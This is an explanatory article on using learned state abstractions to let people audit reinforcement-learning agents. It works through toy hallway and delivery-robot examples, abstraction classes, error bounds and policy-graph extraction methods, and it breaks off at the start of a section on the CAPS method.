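# Can learned state abstractions make an AI agent's decisions auditable by people?

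## What does it mean to audit an agent through a state abstraction?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, such as those needed to play a video game or control a robot. The rule the agent learns is usually stored in a neural network, which contains far too many numbers for anyone to read. A state abstraction is a function that sorts the many situations an agent can meet into a smaller number of groups. Computer scientists first used these functions to make learning and planning more efficient. Some researchers now propose using them for auditing as well. The auditor, a person who checks the agent before it goes into service or after something has gone wrong, would read the groups and what the agent does in each, instead of the network.

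### The vocabulary, in a hallway

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a simple example in which an agent in a wide, empty hallway has to reach the exit at the far end. Suppose the floor is a grid, 10 squares wide and 50 long.

- **State**: everything about the situation that the agent's next decision may depend on. Here it is the agent's square, written as a pair of coordinates (x, y).
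- **Action**: one of the moves open to the agent, such as a step up the hallway, down it, left or right.
- **Reward**: a number that scores each step. Let it be 1 for the step that reaches the exit and 0 for every other step.
- **Policy**: the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Always step up" is a policy, and so is "step up nine times in ten, otherwise left".
- **Discount factor**: a number γ, here 0.9, that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. A reward on the next step counts in full, one on the step after that counts 0.9, and one on the third step counts 0.81.
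- **Value**: the total discounted reward to expect from a state under a given policy. Three steps short of the exit, "always step up" has a value of 0.81.
- **Action value**, or Q-value: the total discounted reward to expect from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards.

The last two are linked. If the action a earns the reward r and leads from state s to state s′, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right],$$

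where π is the policy, V is the value and 𝔼 is the average over whatever chance is involved. Three steps from the exit, a step up has an action value of 0.81. A step left wastes one move, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. A step down wastes two, which leaves about 0.66.

Many agents see only part of their situation at any moment and keep a memory of what came before. That memory is also part of the state, because the next decision may depend on it.

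With 500 squares, an auditor could print the policy as a table and read it. An agent that acts on camera images has more possible states than anyone could list. Its designers cannot store a separate action or value for every state, so they train a neural network to approximate the policy or the action values, which leaves the auditor without a table to read.

### Grouping the states

Abel defines a state abstraction as a function φ from the set of states S to a set of abstract states:

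$$\phi : S \to S_{\phi}.$$

An abstract state is a group of states that φ treats as the same. In the hallway, the agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best move, so a sensible choice is φ(x, y) = y. All ten squares in a row then become one abstract state, reducing 500 states to 50.

An agent can act through such a function. The environment produces a state, φ converts it to an abstract state, and the policy picks an action using only the abstract state. The agent therefore behaves identically in all the states of a group. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) characterises the policies that an abstraction allows in the same way. If φ drops the column, an auditor can conclude without running an experiment that the column cannot have influenced the action.

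The guarantee holds only when the abstraction is built in, so that the agent's decisions pass through it. A post-hoc abstraction is fitted to an agent after training, and the agent does not use it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction between "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" methods and give a case where it is easy to overlook. Some researchers convert a network with memory into a machine with a handful of states and then treat the machine as equivalent to the agent. Milani and colleagues observe that the agent acts as though it were following the machine but internally does something else.

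Either kind of abstraction discards information, and the loss can surface in odd places. Abel considers a version of the hallway in which φ merges the squares of a single row and leaves all the others separate. When the agent steps up out of the merged row, it lands on one particular square of the next row. Which square depends on the column, and φ has just thrown the column away. A model of the abstract problem therefore has to average over the squares inside the group:

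$$P(H \mid G, a) = \sum_{s \in G} w(s) \sum_{s' \in H} T(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here G and H are abstract states, and P is the probability that the action a takes the agent from G to H. T is the same probability for single states, and w(s) is the weight the modeller gives to each state s in G. The weights add up to 1. If all ten squares have equal weight, the model gives each square of the next row a probability of one in ten, although each move in the real hallway has only one possible outcome. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how often the agent visits each state as a natural choice of weight, but adds that the correct weights would depend on the agent's whole history. So an auditor who finds "probability 0.1" on a diagram of abstract states cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the world is random at that point or the grouping has left out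 details that determine the outcome.

### Saliency maps and video summaries

Two other common kinds of explanation for these agents answer narrower questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action, a particular sequence of events, or the whole policy.

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that mattered for a single decision. In a method that Milani and colleagues describe, Greydanus and co-workers blur a patch of the agent's input image and measure how far the policy's output shifts. The map shows where the sensitive patch is, but the viewer has to guess what about the patch mattered and whether it will matter a second later. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps on reinforcement-learning agents and found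 that the resulting explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. They recommend the maps for exploring an agent's behaviour, not explaining it.

A video summary is a short reel of the agent at work. Amir and Amir's method, one of those surveyed by Milani and colleagues, picks clips by the importance of a state, which is the gap between its highest and lowest action values. One step from the exit of the hallway, that gap is 1 minus 0.81, or 0.19. Three steps out, it is about 0.15. A reel chosen by importance alone would favour the agent's last few steps, so Amir and Amir also select for variety. Milani and colleagues think such summaries are useful where the stakes are high, because they show the moments when a bad choice would do the most harm. But they note that the clips do not show how the behaviours fit together, and that in a complicated environment the clips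 may be too far apart in time for the viewer to understand much from them.

A state abstraction lets an auditor make claims about groups of states, such as "in any state of this group, the agent steps up". Such a claim covers states in which the auditor has never watched the agent, and a single counterexample refutes it. An abstract policy graph adds arrows that show which group tends to follow which. However, the auditor loses detail within each group, and averaging can hide a fault that occurs in only a few of the group's states.

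### What "learned" covers

Anyone can write the hallway abstraction by hand, but for an agent that works from images or sensor readings, nobody knows in advance which states belong together, so an algorithm has to find the groups. "Learned" can refer to at least three procedures, which give the auditor very different things to read.

Clustering starts with an already trained agent. In a 2016 study that Milani and colleagues include, Zahavy and co-workers placed states in a space where the network treats nearby states similarly. A human operator then looked for clusters and inspected each one to work out what its states had in common, since the algorithm groups states without interpreting the groups.

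In concept prediction, people first choose a vocabulary, such as "obstacle ahead" or "exit in view", and then train a network to predict each concept from the raw input. The abstract state is the combination of predictions. Ten yes-or-no concepts give at most 1,024 combinations, each already described by its concepts' names, though a name doesn't guarantee that the network detects what it describes.

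The remaining procedure involves no naming. Any deep network turns its input into internal features, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that these features can be regarded as a state abstraction and the layers after them as the part that estimates value. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* deliberately trains φ from the agent's own experience. The network learns to infer which action led from one state to the next and to distinguish real successions of states from false ones. The resulting abstraction may serve the agent very well, but a person who inspects it finds lists of numbers. Since nearly every input can produce its own list, there may be hardly any groups until somebody adds a clustering step.

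Having fewer states often does not make an abstraction easier to read. Researchers extract the small machines mentioned above from networks with memory, using a minimisation step that merges states wherever it can. Milani and colleagues report that this step can merge states with different meanings, which makes the smaller machine harder to understand. Danesh and co-workers responded with a gentler reduction that keeps the policy's key decision points separate. An abstraction can also be readable without being small, as with a full square-by-square description of a chessboard, which hardly compresses anything.

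A compact state abstraction may not be readable, because most of the theory was not developed with human readers in mind. Abel asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient for an algorithm to construct, and shorten planning or learning. A grouping of states can meet all three requirements and still mean nothing to a person. Milani and colleagues list it as an advantage of abstract states that people need to understand only the similarity measure behind the groups and the model that summarises the policy. But if that measure is distance between a network's internal features, nobody understands it in the sense an audit requires, and the auditor is left with an object that is smaller but still opaque.

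### Prediction, reasons and acceptability

An auditor may want to predict what the agent will do, learn why it did something, or judge whether its goal or rule is acceptable. Success at prediction should not count as success at all three, though researchers sometimes treat it that way.

Suppose that a green lamp hung over the exit every time the hallway agent trained. One agent has learned to walk towards the far end. Another has learned to walk towards the lamp. On every recorded step both move up, and the abstraction that groups squares by row predicts both of them perfectly. It has perfect action fidelity, the share of steps on which an abstraction predicts the action that the agent takes. Yet the reasons differ, and the difference comes out when someone moves the lamp to the near end and the second agent turns round. No quantity of ordinary records would have revealed it, because in the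 records the lamp and the far end always coincide. Finding the reason takes an intervention, a deliberate change to see whether the action changes, or else an agent whose construction rules one of the reasons out. (The word "fidelity" can mislead here. Milani and colleagues define it as how faithful an explanation is to the model's prediction, which is agreement in output and leaves the cause open.)

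Explanations in words can fail in the same way. Some methods learn from people's explanations of actions and then attach similar sentences to the agent's moves. Milani and colleagues caution that these sentences may be plausible without being valid, since they reflect how a person would reason about the task. Such sentences could raise an auditor's trust, and perhaps help the auditor guess the next move, without accurately describing what caused the last one. Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful does not show whether it is valid, and only 12 of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues surveyed included a user study.

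Judging an agent's goal takes more than predicting its actions. Suppose two agents are in the same hallway. One earns a reward of 1 for leaving, and the other loses 1 for every step it spends inside, with no discounting. Both learn to walk straight to the exit, so their actions match in every state, as does any summary of those actions. If a trapdoor that ends the run with no reward is then added next to the starting square and both agents relearn, the first walks past it and the second jumps in. An auditor who could perfectly predict behaviour in the original hallway could not have told from that which goal an agent had. Even an auditor who knew the goal would need some outside standard to judge whether it was the right one.

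A diagram of groups and actions does not list what the agent stands to gain. Other methods come closer. In reward decomposition, which Milani and colleagues also cover, the designer splits the reward into named parts, such as progress and collisions, so that each action value becomes a sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a),$$

with one term for each part c. An auditor can then see that the agent accepted a likely collision because the term for progress outweighed it. But the designer has to make the split before training starts, so the method is of no help with an agent that arrives already trained.

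European law gives one benchmark for what a human overseer should be able to do. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own over-reliance on it, and override or stop it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies these requirements from 2 December 2027 to uses Annex III of the AI Act classes as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products Annex I covers.

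## What must an abstraction keep for an auditor to learn why the agent acted?

Grouping states discards information, so what an auditor can learn from the groups depends on the rule for merging states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts previously proposed rules into five classes. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task like the hallway, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the classes and lists what each one guarantees to a planning or learning algorithm. The classes are also useful for thinking about audits, because each one determines which differences between states are kept.

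### A robot with two reasons to detour

Suppose a delivery robot can either drive down an aisle or take a detour past a charging point. The discount factor is 0.9 and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In one state, a person is standing in the aisle. In another, the aisle is empty but the battery is low. The robot takes the detour in both states.

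| State | Value of the aisle | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the aisle | 2 | 6 |
| Low battery, aisle empty | 3 | 6 |

The figures are optimal action values (Q*), the action values under the best possible policy, π*. We assume for now that the robot has learned this policy. It makes one detour because of a person and the other because of its battery, and the auditor wants to find this out.

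### Five rules for merging states

The table runs from the finest class, which merges the fewest states, to the coarsest.

| Class | Two states may share a group when | What an auditor can learn from the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance, or bisimulation | every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group | what each action earns and where it leads |
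| Qπ-irrelevance | every action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows | how different policies for the same task compare |
| Q*-irrelevance | every action has the same optimal value in both | by how much the best action beats the others |
| a*-irrelevance | both have the same best action, with the same value | what the agent will do and how much reward it can expect |
| π*-irrelevance | both have the same best action | what the agent will do |

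Model-irrelevance needs two equations. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains, the rewards and the transitions between groups both have to match:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_2,a),$$

for every action a and every abstract state G, where R is the immediate reward. The sums compare the chances of reaching a group, so two states may lead to different places as long as the abstraction merges those places too. The rows of the hallway meet this condition, since a step up from any column lands in the next row.

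Each condition implies the one below it in the table. If two states offer the same rewards and lead to the same groups, any policy that treats merged states alike earns as much from one as from the other. Action values that agree under every such policy also agree under the best one. If all the optimal action values agree, so do the best action and its value.

### Groups that predict the action

π*-irrelevance groups the robot's two states together because the detour is the best action in both. They also share a group under a*-irrelevance because the detour is worth 6 in both. The auditor can then predict the robot's action perfectly in these states, but cannot tell from the group whether the robot took a detour because the aisle was occupied or because its battery was low. If the owner fits a larger battery, some of the detours should stop, but the auditor cannot tell from the group which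 ones.

Such a coarse rule is appealing because it is easy to apply. Jong and Stone, whose "policy irrelevance" is one source of the π* class, contrast it with the older practice of comparing one-step models, which requires the true model of the environment. An auditor has a similar reason to like the rule, since running the agent's policy in two states is enough to find out whether it acts the same way in both.

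But π*-irrelevance can also make the agent's behaviour look arbitrary. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into a room where pressing a button earns 1, or right into a room where pressing a button earns 0.2. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so π*-irrelevance merges them. An abstract policy graph would then show the robot always turning left even though both turns lead to the same node. An algorithm that plans on the merged model also cannot tell which turn is better. Walsh and colleagues state that, in general, the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original problem under the other four classes, but may not be under π*-irrelevance. a*-irrelevance would keep the rooms apart, because pressing the button is worth 1 in one room and 0.2 in the other.

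When an agent learns through a*-irrelevance groups, Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience) may not settle on stable values unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed while it learns.

### Groups that keep the rejected action

When people ask why an agent did something, they usually want to know why it chose that action over another. Answering them requires the value of the action the agent rejected. Q*-irrelevance keeps that value, so it separates the robot's two states, because the aisle is worth 2 in one and 3 in the other. The auditor now sees one group in which the detour is worth 4 more than the aisle and another in which it is worth 3 more.

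Keeping information about rejected actions makes an abstraction larger. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose states have four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the colour or the counter. Advancing the colour is never the best action, but the penalty for doing so depends on the current colour. Q*-irrelevance therefore has to keep the colour along with X and Y. The a* class keeps only X and Y, and the π* class keeps only X. If the colour and the counter have d settings each, the full state space grows with d² and the Q* abstraction grows with d, while the a* and π* abstractions stay the same size. But an auditor who wants to know why the agent never advances the colour needs the colour variable, which a* and π* discard.

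A difference in value does not identify its cause. The auditor can see that the aisle has a lower value in one group than in the other, but someone still has to look at the states in each group to find out that a person is involved. Q*-irrelevance also separates the two states only because their aisle values happen to differ, and a difference in people or batteries does not guarantee a difference in value.

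### Groups that keep the consequences

Suppose that both aisle values were 3, for different reasons. If the robot enters the occupied aisle, it has to wait behind the person, so it earns only 0.3 on that step but ends up in a position worth 3. If it enters the empty aisle with a low battery, it earns 0.75 on that step but then runs out of power near the far end, in a position worth 2.5. The totals are equal:

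$$0.3 + 0.9 \times 3 \;=\; 3 \;=\; 0.75 + 0.9 \times 2.5.$$

If the detours match as well, Q*-irrelevance merges the two states. Model-irrelevance keeps them apart because their immediate rewards differ. It would also keep them apart if the rewards matched but the aisle led to different groups. If both the rewards and the groups matched, it would merge them too.

Qπ-irrelevance also separates this pair because it compares the states under every policy, including bad ones. If the robot stopped for good after its first step and earned nothing more, entering the aisle would be worth 0.3 in one state and 0.75 in the other. Some pairs, however, are separated only by model-irrelevance. For example, every action in one state might give a reward of 0.9 and end the run, while every action in another gives no reward at first and then a reward of 1 on the following step, whatever the agent does. Both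 states are worth 0.9 under any policy, so Qπ-irrelevance merges them, although the rewards arrive at different times and by different routes.

These finer classes help an auditor answer questions about changes. The auditor can keep using groups that satisfy Qπ-irrelevance after developers retrain the agent on the same task, as long as the new policy still treats merged states alike. Model-irrelevance also lets the auditor trace each action to its results, which comes closest to what the auditor needs to judge whether the agent's goal is acceptable.

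Even so, model-irrelevance keeps only differences that eventually affect rewards. A designer might set the same low reward for hitting an occupied pram as for hitting a trolley of boxes, each standing still in the aisle. If everything that follows is also the same in reward, model-irrelevance groups the pram and the trolley together. An auditor who asks whether the robot is more careful around people than around boxes needs a distinction that the designer left out of the reward, and would have to require the abstraction to keep it before any states are merged.

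Abstractions that a network learns can depend on reward in the same way. In *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, François-Lavet, Precup and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn each state into a few numbers, from which other parts of the system predict the reward, the next abstract state and the action values. They point out that if the system only had to predict the next abstract state, it could do so perfectly by mapping every state to the same point, which would leave the abstraction empty. Having to predict rewards and action values too prevents a total collapse, but the researchers still found a pressure to drop information, mainly about states many steps away from any reward. They countered it with a penalty for placing different states too close together. With that penalty, the network produced a sensible two-dimensional map of a labyrinth that contained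 no rewards. They argue that an agent's decisions become easier to interpret when its rewards and transitions are expressed in such a space. Without a safeguard of this kind, an auditor could find that the abstraction omits a hazard the agent meets long before any reward.

### How much a merge can cost

States rarely match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random task with 100 states and found that no two had identical optimal action values, so exact Q*-irrelevance merged nothing. An auditor should expect the same from an agent that works from camera images. Abel and colleagues therefore allow two states to share a group if their optimal values are close for every action:

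$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a.$$

In the original example, the robot's two states differ by 1 for the aisle and by 0 for the detour. The abstraction keeps them separate if ε is below 1 and may merge them if ε is 1 or more, so the choice of ε determines which of the agent's reasons the abstraction can preserve.

Abel and colleagues proved a limit on the reward that this kind of merging can cost:

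$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and V^φ is the value, in the original task, of the policy that is best in the merged task. The inequality holds for every state s.

In the proof, the value of an action in a group is an average over the group's members, so it can be wrong by ε. It also depends on the values of later groups, which have their own errors. With a discount factor of γ, these errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 10. At worst, the merged task's value for a poor action is 10 too high and its value for the best action is 10 too low, so the agent may choose an action that is 20 worse. It may repeat this mistake on every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ), to 200.

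A limit of 200 is useless when no total can exceed 10. At this discount, the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.05. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the auditor would need an ε of 0.005, one two-hundredth of the gap between the robot's two aisle values. In general, the limit is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so an agent that looks further ahead needs tighter groups. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.005.

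Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit. In Abel and colleagues' experiments the discount was 0.95, which makes 20 the largest possible total reward. At ε = 0.02 the formula gives a limit of 16 on the loss. But in Taxi, a task in which the agent drives passengers to their destinations, the number of states shrank with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 and the agent lost nothing. Beyond 0.025 its performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task, because the agent can't earn any reward once merging states removes a fact it needs to reach its goal. In the random task, which has many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly instead. An auditor therefore can't assume that making a diagram slightly simpler will make it only slightly worse.

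Merging the two states loses the robot no reward. The merge satisfies a*-irrelevance, and Walsh and colleagues showed that planning on a task merged this way still produces the best policy. But the auditor can no longer tell why the robot acted. Limits on value loss concern how well an agent performs when it acts through the groups, and they do not measure how much a reader fails to learn.

Approximate model-irrelevance has a still weaker guarantee. Here ε caps the differences in immediate reward and in the chance of reaching each group, and the limit from Abel and colleagues' formula grows with the number of states. For the hallway's 500 squares and a discount of 0.9, the formula gives about 900,000ε, so ε would have to be around 0.00001 for the limit to be informative.

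Many trained agents output only action probabilities, and grouping states by these probabilities hides even more. Another rule that Abel and colleagues analyse converts each state's optimal action values into probabilities that rise exponentially with value, then merges states whose probabilities are close. For the robot, the probability of choosing the aisle is 1.8% when a person is there and 4.7% when the battery is low. A tolerance of three percentage points is enough to merge the two states, although their aisle values differ by a tenth of the largest possible total. When an agent strongly prefers one action, its probabilities contain little information about the alternatives.

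Any tolerance also makes the groups depend on the order of merging. If the aisle is worth 2, 2.6 and 3.2 in three otherwise identical states and ε is 0.7, the middle state can join either of the others, but all three cannot share a group. The algorithm in these experiments goes through the states one at a time, so Abel and colleagues shuffled the order between trials. Two auditors who run it on the same task can get different diagrams.

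Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same limit to choose concepts for a readable agent. They select concepts by their abstraction error, the largest difference in action value between states that the concepts fail to separate. They too distinguish separating states with different best actions, which helps an agent learn, from separating states with different action values, which the guarantee requires.

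### Size against accuracy

A larger ε can give the auditor fewer groups to read, at the price of a rougher summary. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, treat this exchange as data compression, where a shorter code gives a less exact copy of the original. In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns by watching an expert. The researchers ask how few abstract states it needs in order to decide about as well as the expert does. An auditor could ask the same question with the trained agent in the role of the expert. The aim is to find the abstraction φ that makes this sum as small as possible:

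$$J[\phi] = |S_{\phi}| + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\left[ V^{\pi_E}(s) - V^{\pi_{\phi}}(\phi(s)) \right].$$

The first term is the number of abstract states, or groups. The bracket is the value lost when the expert's policy, marked with the subscript E, is replaced by one that depends only on the groups. The average weights each state by ρ, which reflects how often the expert visits it. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how heavily lost value counts. At β = 0, only the number of groups matters, so the best abstraction puts every state in one group. As β rises, adding groups to avoid losing value becomes worthwhile.

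Merging the robot's two states removes one abstract state and loses no value, because a policy given only the merged group can still take the detour. The merge therefore lowers J by 1 for any β. Raising β does not restore the reason for the detour, because J does not measure whether the abstraction keeps reasons.

Weighting by visits creates a separate risk, because it adds little penalty for hiding faults in rare situations, which are often what an audit is meant to find. Suppose the robot finds a person in the aisle once in 10,000 steps, and an abstraction merges this state with the common one where the aisle is clear, the battery is full and the robot drives straight on. The summary now has the robot driving at a person, an action with a value of 2 where the detour has a value of 6. The loss of 4 in that state adds only 0.0004β to J, and the merge removes an abstract state. Even allowing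 for some lost value in the states that lead there, β would have to be in the hundreds or thousands before the merge stopped lowering J.

Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise J, so their algorithm works on a substitute:

$$\hat{J}[\phi] = H(S_{\phi}) + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\phi}(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big) \right].$$

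H is the entropy of the groups, roughly the average number of bits it takes to name the current one. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's action probabilities are from the expert's. Abel and colleagues prove that a low score on the substitute also limits J, but the link is loose. Once the average divergence reaches one half, the result no longer rules out any loss of value, however large. More importantly for an auditor, the substitute, unlike J, scores agreement in actions directly, so it favours abstractions that predict the expert's actions well.

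The experiments produced that kind of abstraction. The main test was a grid of 11 by 11 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with a reward in the top right corner. The expert followed the best policy, except that on each step it had a 5% chance of choosing an action at random. At β = 0 the algorithm typically produced a single group and lost about 0.45 in value. From about β = 1 it matched the expert. One abstraction that matched the expert had four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, so the agent goes up in one set of squares and right in another. Raising β further produced five and then nine groups but didn't improve performance. The four-group map is easy to read and describes almost completely what the expert does, but it doesn't show why the expert does it.

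Abel and colleagues also applied a version of the method to the video game Breakout, where a network compressed the screens and a second process tried to reconstruct them from the compressed form. The weight on matching the expert's actions, β, affected how much of the scene could be recovered. The reconstructed screens were poor when β was low, but showed the position of the paddle and the shape of the remaining bricks when it was high.

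*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) objects that the abstraction this approach produces is not, in general, a bisimulation. The merged task can represent only the policies that the abstraction was trained on, and nobody can use it to plan for a new task. If the reward moved to a different room, the four-group map would not help anyone work out what the agent should do. The paper instead uses a related form of compression to look for approximate bisimulations.

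An auditor could also compress the states but measure loss differently. Suppose the second term of J counted errors in the value of every action, including the rejected ones. Merging the robot's two states would replace the aisle values of 2 and 3 with their average, 2.5, an error of 0.5 in each state. If the robot spent 5% of its time in each state, the merge would add 0.05β to the sum while removing one abstract state, so the states would stay separate once β exceeded 20. Compression can preserve reasons of this kind, but only if someone includes them in the objective and accepts a larger diagram.

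### The task, the outcomes and the network

The Q*, a* and π* groups of a task depend on its rewards and transitions, so an auditor could work them out before anyone had trained an agent. They would be the same for a good agent and a bad one. The robot example avoided this difficulty by assuming that the robot had learned the best policy, but real agents often have not.

One remedy is to replace the optimal action values with those of the agent's own policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) takes a related step by setting out conditions for merging states when estimating the reward a given policy would bring in from data collected under a different policy. It notes that earlier work on abstraction had concentrated on learning policies. Groups of this kind do describe the agent under audit, but only in terms of the reward its behaviour brings in.

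The network's own estimate of an action's value may differ from the true value. Suppose that entering the occupied aisle is really worth 2 but the network estimates 5. The robot still correctly takes the detour, but an auditor who sees only the true values can't tell that the network rated the detour just 1 higher than driving at the person. A network that outputs only action probabilities may contain no estimate of value at all. In that case, "the detour was worth more" describes the results of the policy, not a comparison that the network made.

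The classes also do not depend on how a network arrives at its outputs. One of the two hallway agents follows the far end and the other follows the lamp, but they earn the same rewards and take the same actions in every recorded state. All five rules therefore group the states the same way for both agents.

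## How is a readable abstraction extracted from an agent that is already trained?

An auditor can usually get a recording of a trained agent at work, and often the network's estimate of each state's value, but has no table of optimal action values for grouping states. Extraction methods therefore group states using the recording and any value estimates, so the groups describe a particular agent and not just its task. They are still post-hoc abstractions.

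Most of the methods below produce an abstract policy graph. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists nine works that imitate a trained policy with a graph and 17 that use a decision tree.

### Splitting groups by value

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced abstract policy graphs and an algorithm for drawing them, APG Gen. The algorithm needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, an estimate of each state's value, and a set of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. It also needs yes-or-no features for describing states, such as "has the key". If the agent works from camera images, somebody has to supply these features, but the network can still use the images.

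The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Discard every transition in which the agent took an action that its current policy would not take, since recordings from training contain many of these. Sort the rest into groups by action.
2. In each group, measure how much each feature matters for the value of the states.
3. Find the group with the most important feature of all and split it in two, according to whether a state has that feature. Measure importance again in both halves.
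4. Repeat until no feature in any group has an importance above a threshold, ε.
5. Draw an arrow from each group to every group that follows it, and label the arrow with the share of the first group's transitions that lead there.

For a yes-or-no feature f in a group c, the importance is

$$I_f(c) = \left(q_{f0}(c) - q_{f1}(c)\right)\sqrt{p_{f0}(c)\,p_{f1}(c)}.$$

Here q is the mean value of the states without the feature (subscript 0) or with it (subscript 1), and p is their share of the group. The algorithm ignores the sign of the result. Suppose half the states in a group have a key, with a mean value of 8, and the other half have no key and a mean value of 3. The importance of the key is 5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 2.5. If wall colour also divides the group in half, but the means are 5.6 and 5.4, its importance is only 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits the group by the key and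 ignores the walls.

Each group has a short description listing the agent's action and the features the algorithm used to split the group off. Topin and Veloso suggest that a person could use the graph to look for loops, follow common routes, and check that the agent ignores features it should ignore.

The algorithm was tested in PrereqWorld, an invented production task where the agent must make a particular item. Some items require others as ingredients, which are used up in the making, and the agent can hold only one of each item. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that does not complete the task, and rewards are not discounted. In one small example, the final item (call it a chair) requires a frame and a bolt, and the frame also requires a bolt.

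| The agent has | Its next action | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | make a bolt | −3 |
| a bolt | make a frame | −2 |
| a frame | make a bolt | −1 |
| a frame and a bolt | make the chair | 0 |

The agent makes a bolt in two situations, whose values differ by 2. If the recording contains both equally often, the importance of having a frame in that group is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Topin and Veloso's algorithm splits a group only when the importance exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1 in PrereqWorld, so the two situations stay together. The graph then has arrows from "make a bolt" to both "make a frame" and "make the chair", each with a probability of one half, although nothing in this example is random. With a slightly lower threshold, the graph becomes a plain chain of four steps.

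The experiments used larger tasks, including one with 15 items and 32,768 possible states. When the algorithm received transitions from only 10% of the unfinished states, it correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. With 80% of the states, it reached 98.7%. The graphs stayed small: as the number of possible states rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of groups grew less than proportionally to the number of items. But each recording contained half as many transitions as there were unfinished states, or about 268 million for the largest task. The policies came from value iteration, a method that computes the value of every state, rather than from neural networks, so these 2019 results do not show how well the algorithm works with a network's rougher estimates.

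### What splitting by value leaves out

Sorting by action and then by value is close to a*-irrelevance, but uses the agent's own values instead of the optimal ones. It hides the same kind of reason. The delivery robot takes one detour because of a person and another because of a low battery, but both are worth 6, so APG Gen leaves the two states in one group. Topin and Veloso point out that other measures could replace the value of the state. The value of the rejected action, taking the aisle, would work here. It is 2 in one state and 3 in the other, so if the two states are equally common, the presence of a person has an importance of 0.5, and any threshold below 0.5 separates them.

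Rare features are a harder problem. Topin and Veloso describe importance as the expected change in value when a feature switches on or off, but the square root makes it at most half the difference between the two means, and far less when the feature is rare. If 1% of a group's states have a feature, the square root is about 0.1. At a threshold of 1, the feature has to change the mean value by more than 10 to cause a split, whereas a feature that half the states have only has to change it by more than 2. The robot's total reward cannot exceed 10, so a feature that rare cannot cause a split at this threshold, even if it marks a very dangerous situation.

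The algorithm can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a state is worth 8 if the robot is near a customer with a parcel or near the depot without one, and 3 if it is near a customer without a parcel or near the depot with one. If all four cases are equally common, the mean value is 5.5 with or without a parcel, and 5.5 near a customer or near the depot. Both features therefore have an importance of zero, and the algorithm stops without separating the good states from the bad ones. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors in their experiments to a related problem, which is that the algorithm always splits on the most important feature first.

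An auditor also has to know the agent's action before placing a new state in a group, because each group's description includes the action and the features alone may fit several groups. The graph is more useful for predicting what happens afterwards, since its arrows give the probability of each next group. These predictions assume that the next group depends only on the current one, and in tasks involving chance they became less accurate the further ahead they went.

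### Clustering a short recording

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPS, a method that works from fewer than 500 recorded steps. It accepts continuous features, such as position and speed, and policies that choose between actions at random. For each step, CAPS stores the state, the action, the next state, the network's estimate of the state's value and the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions.

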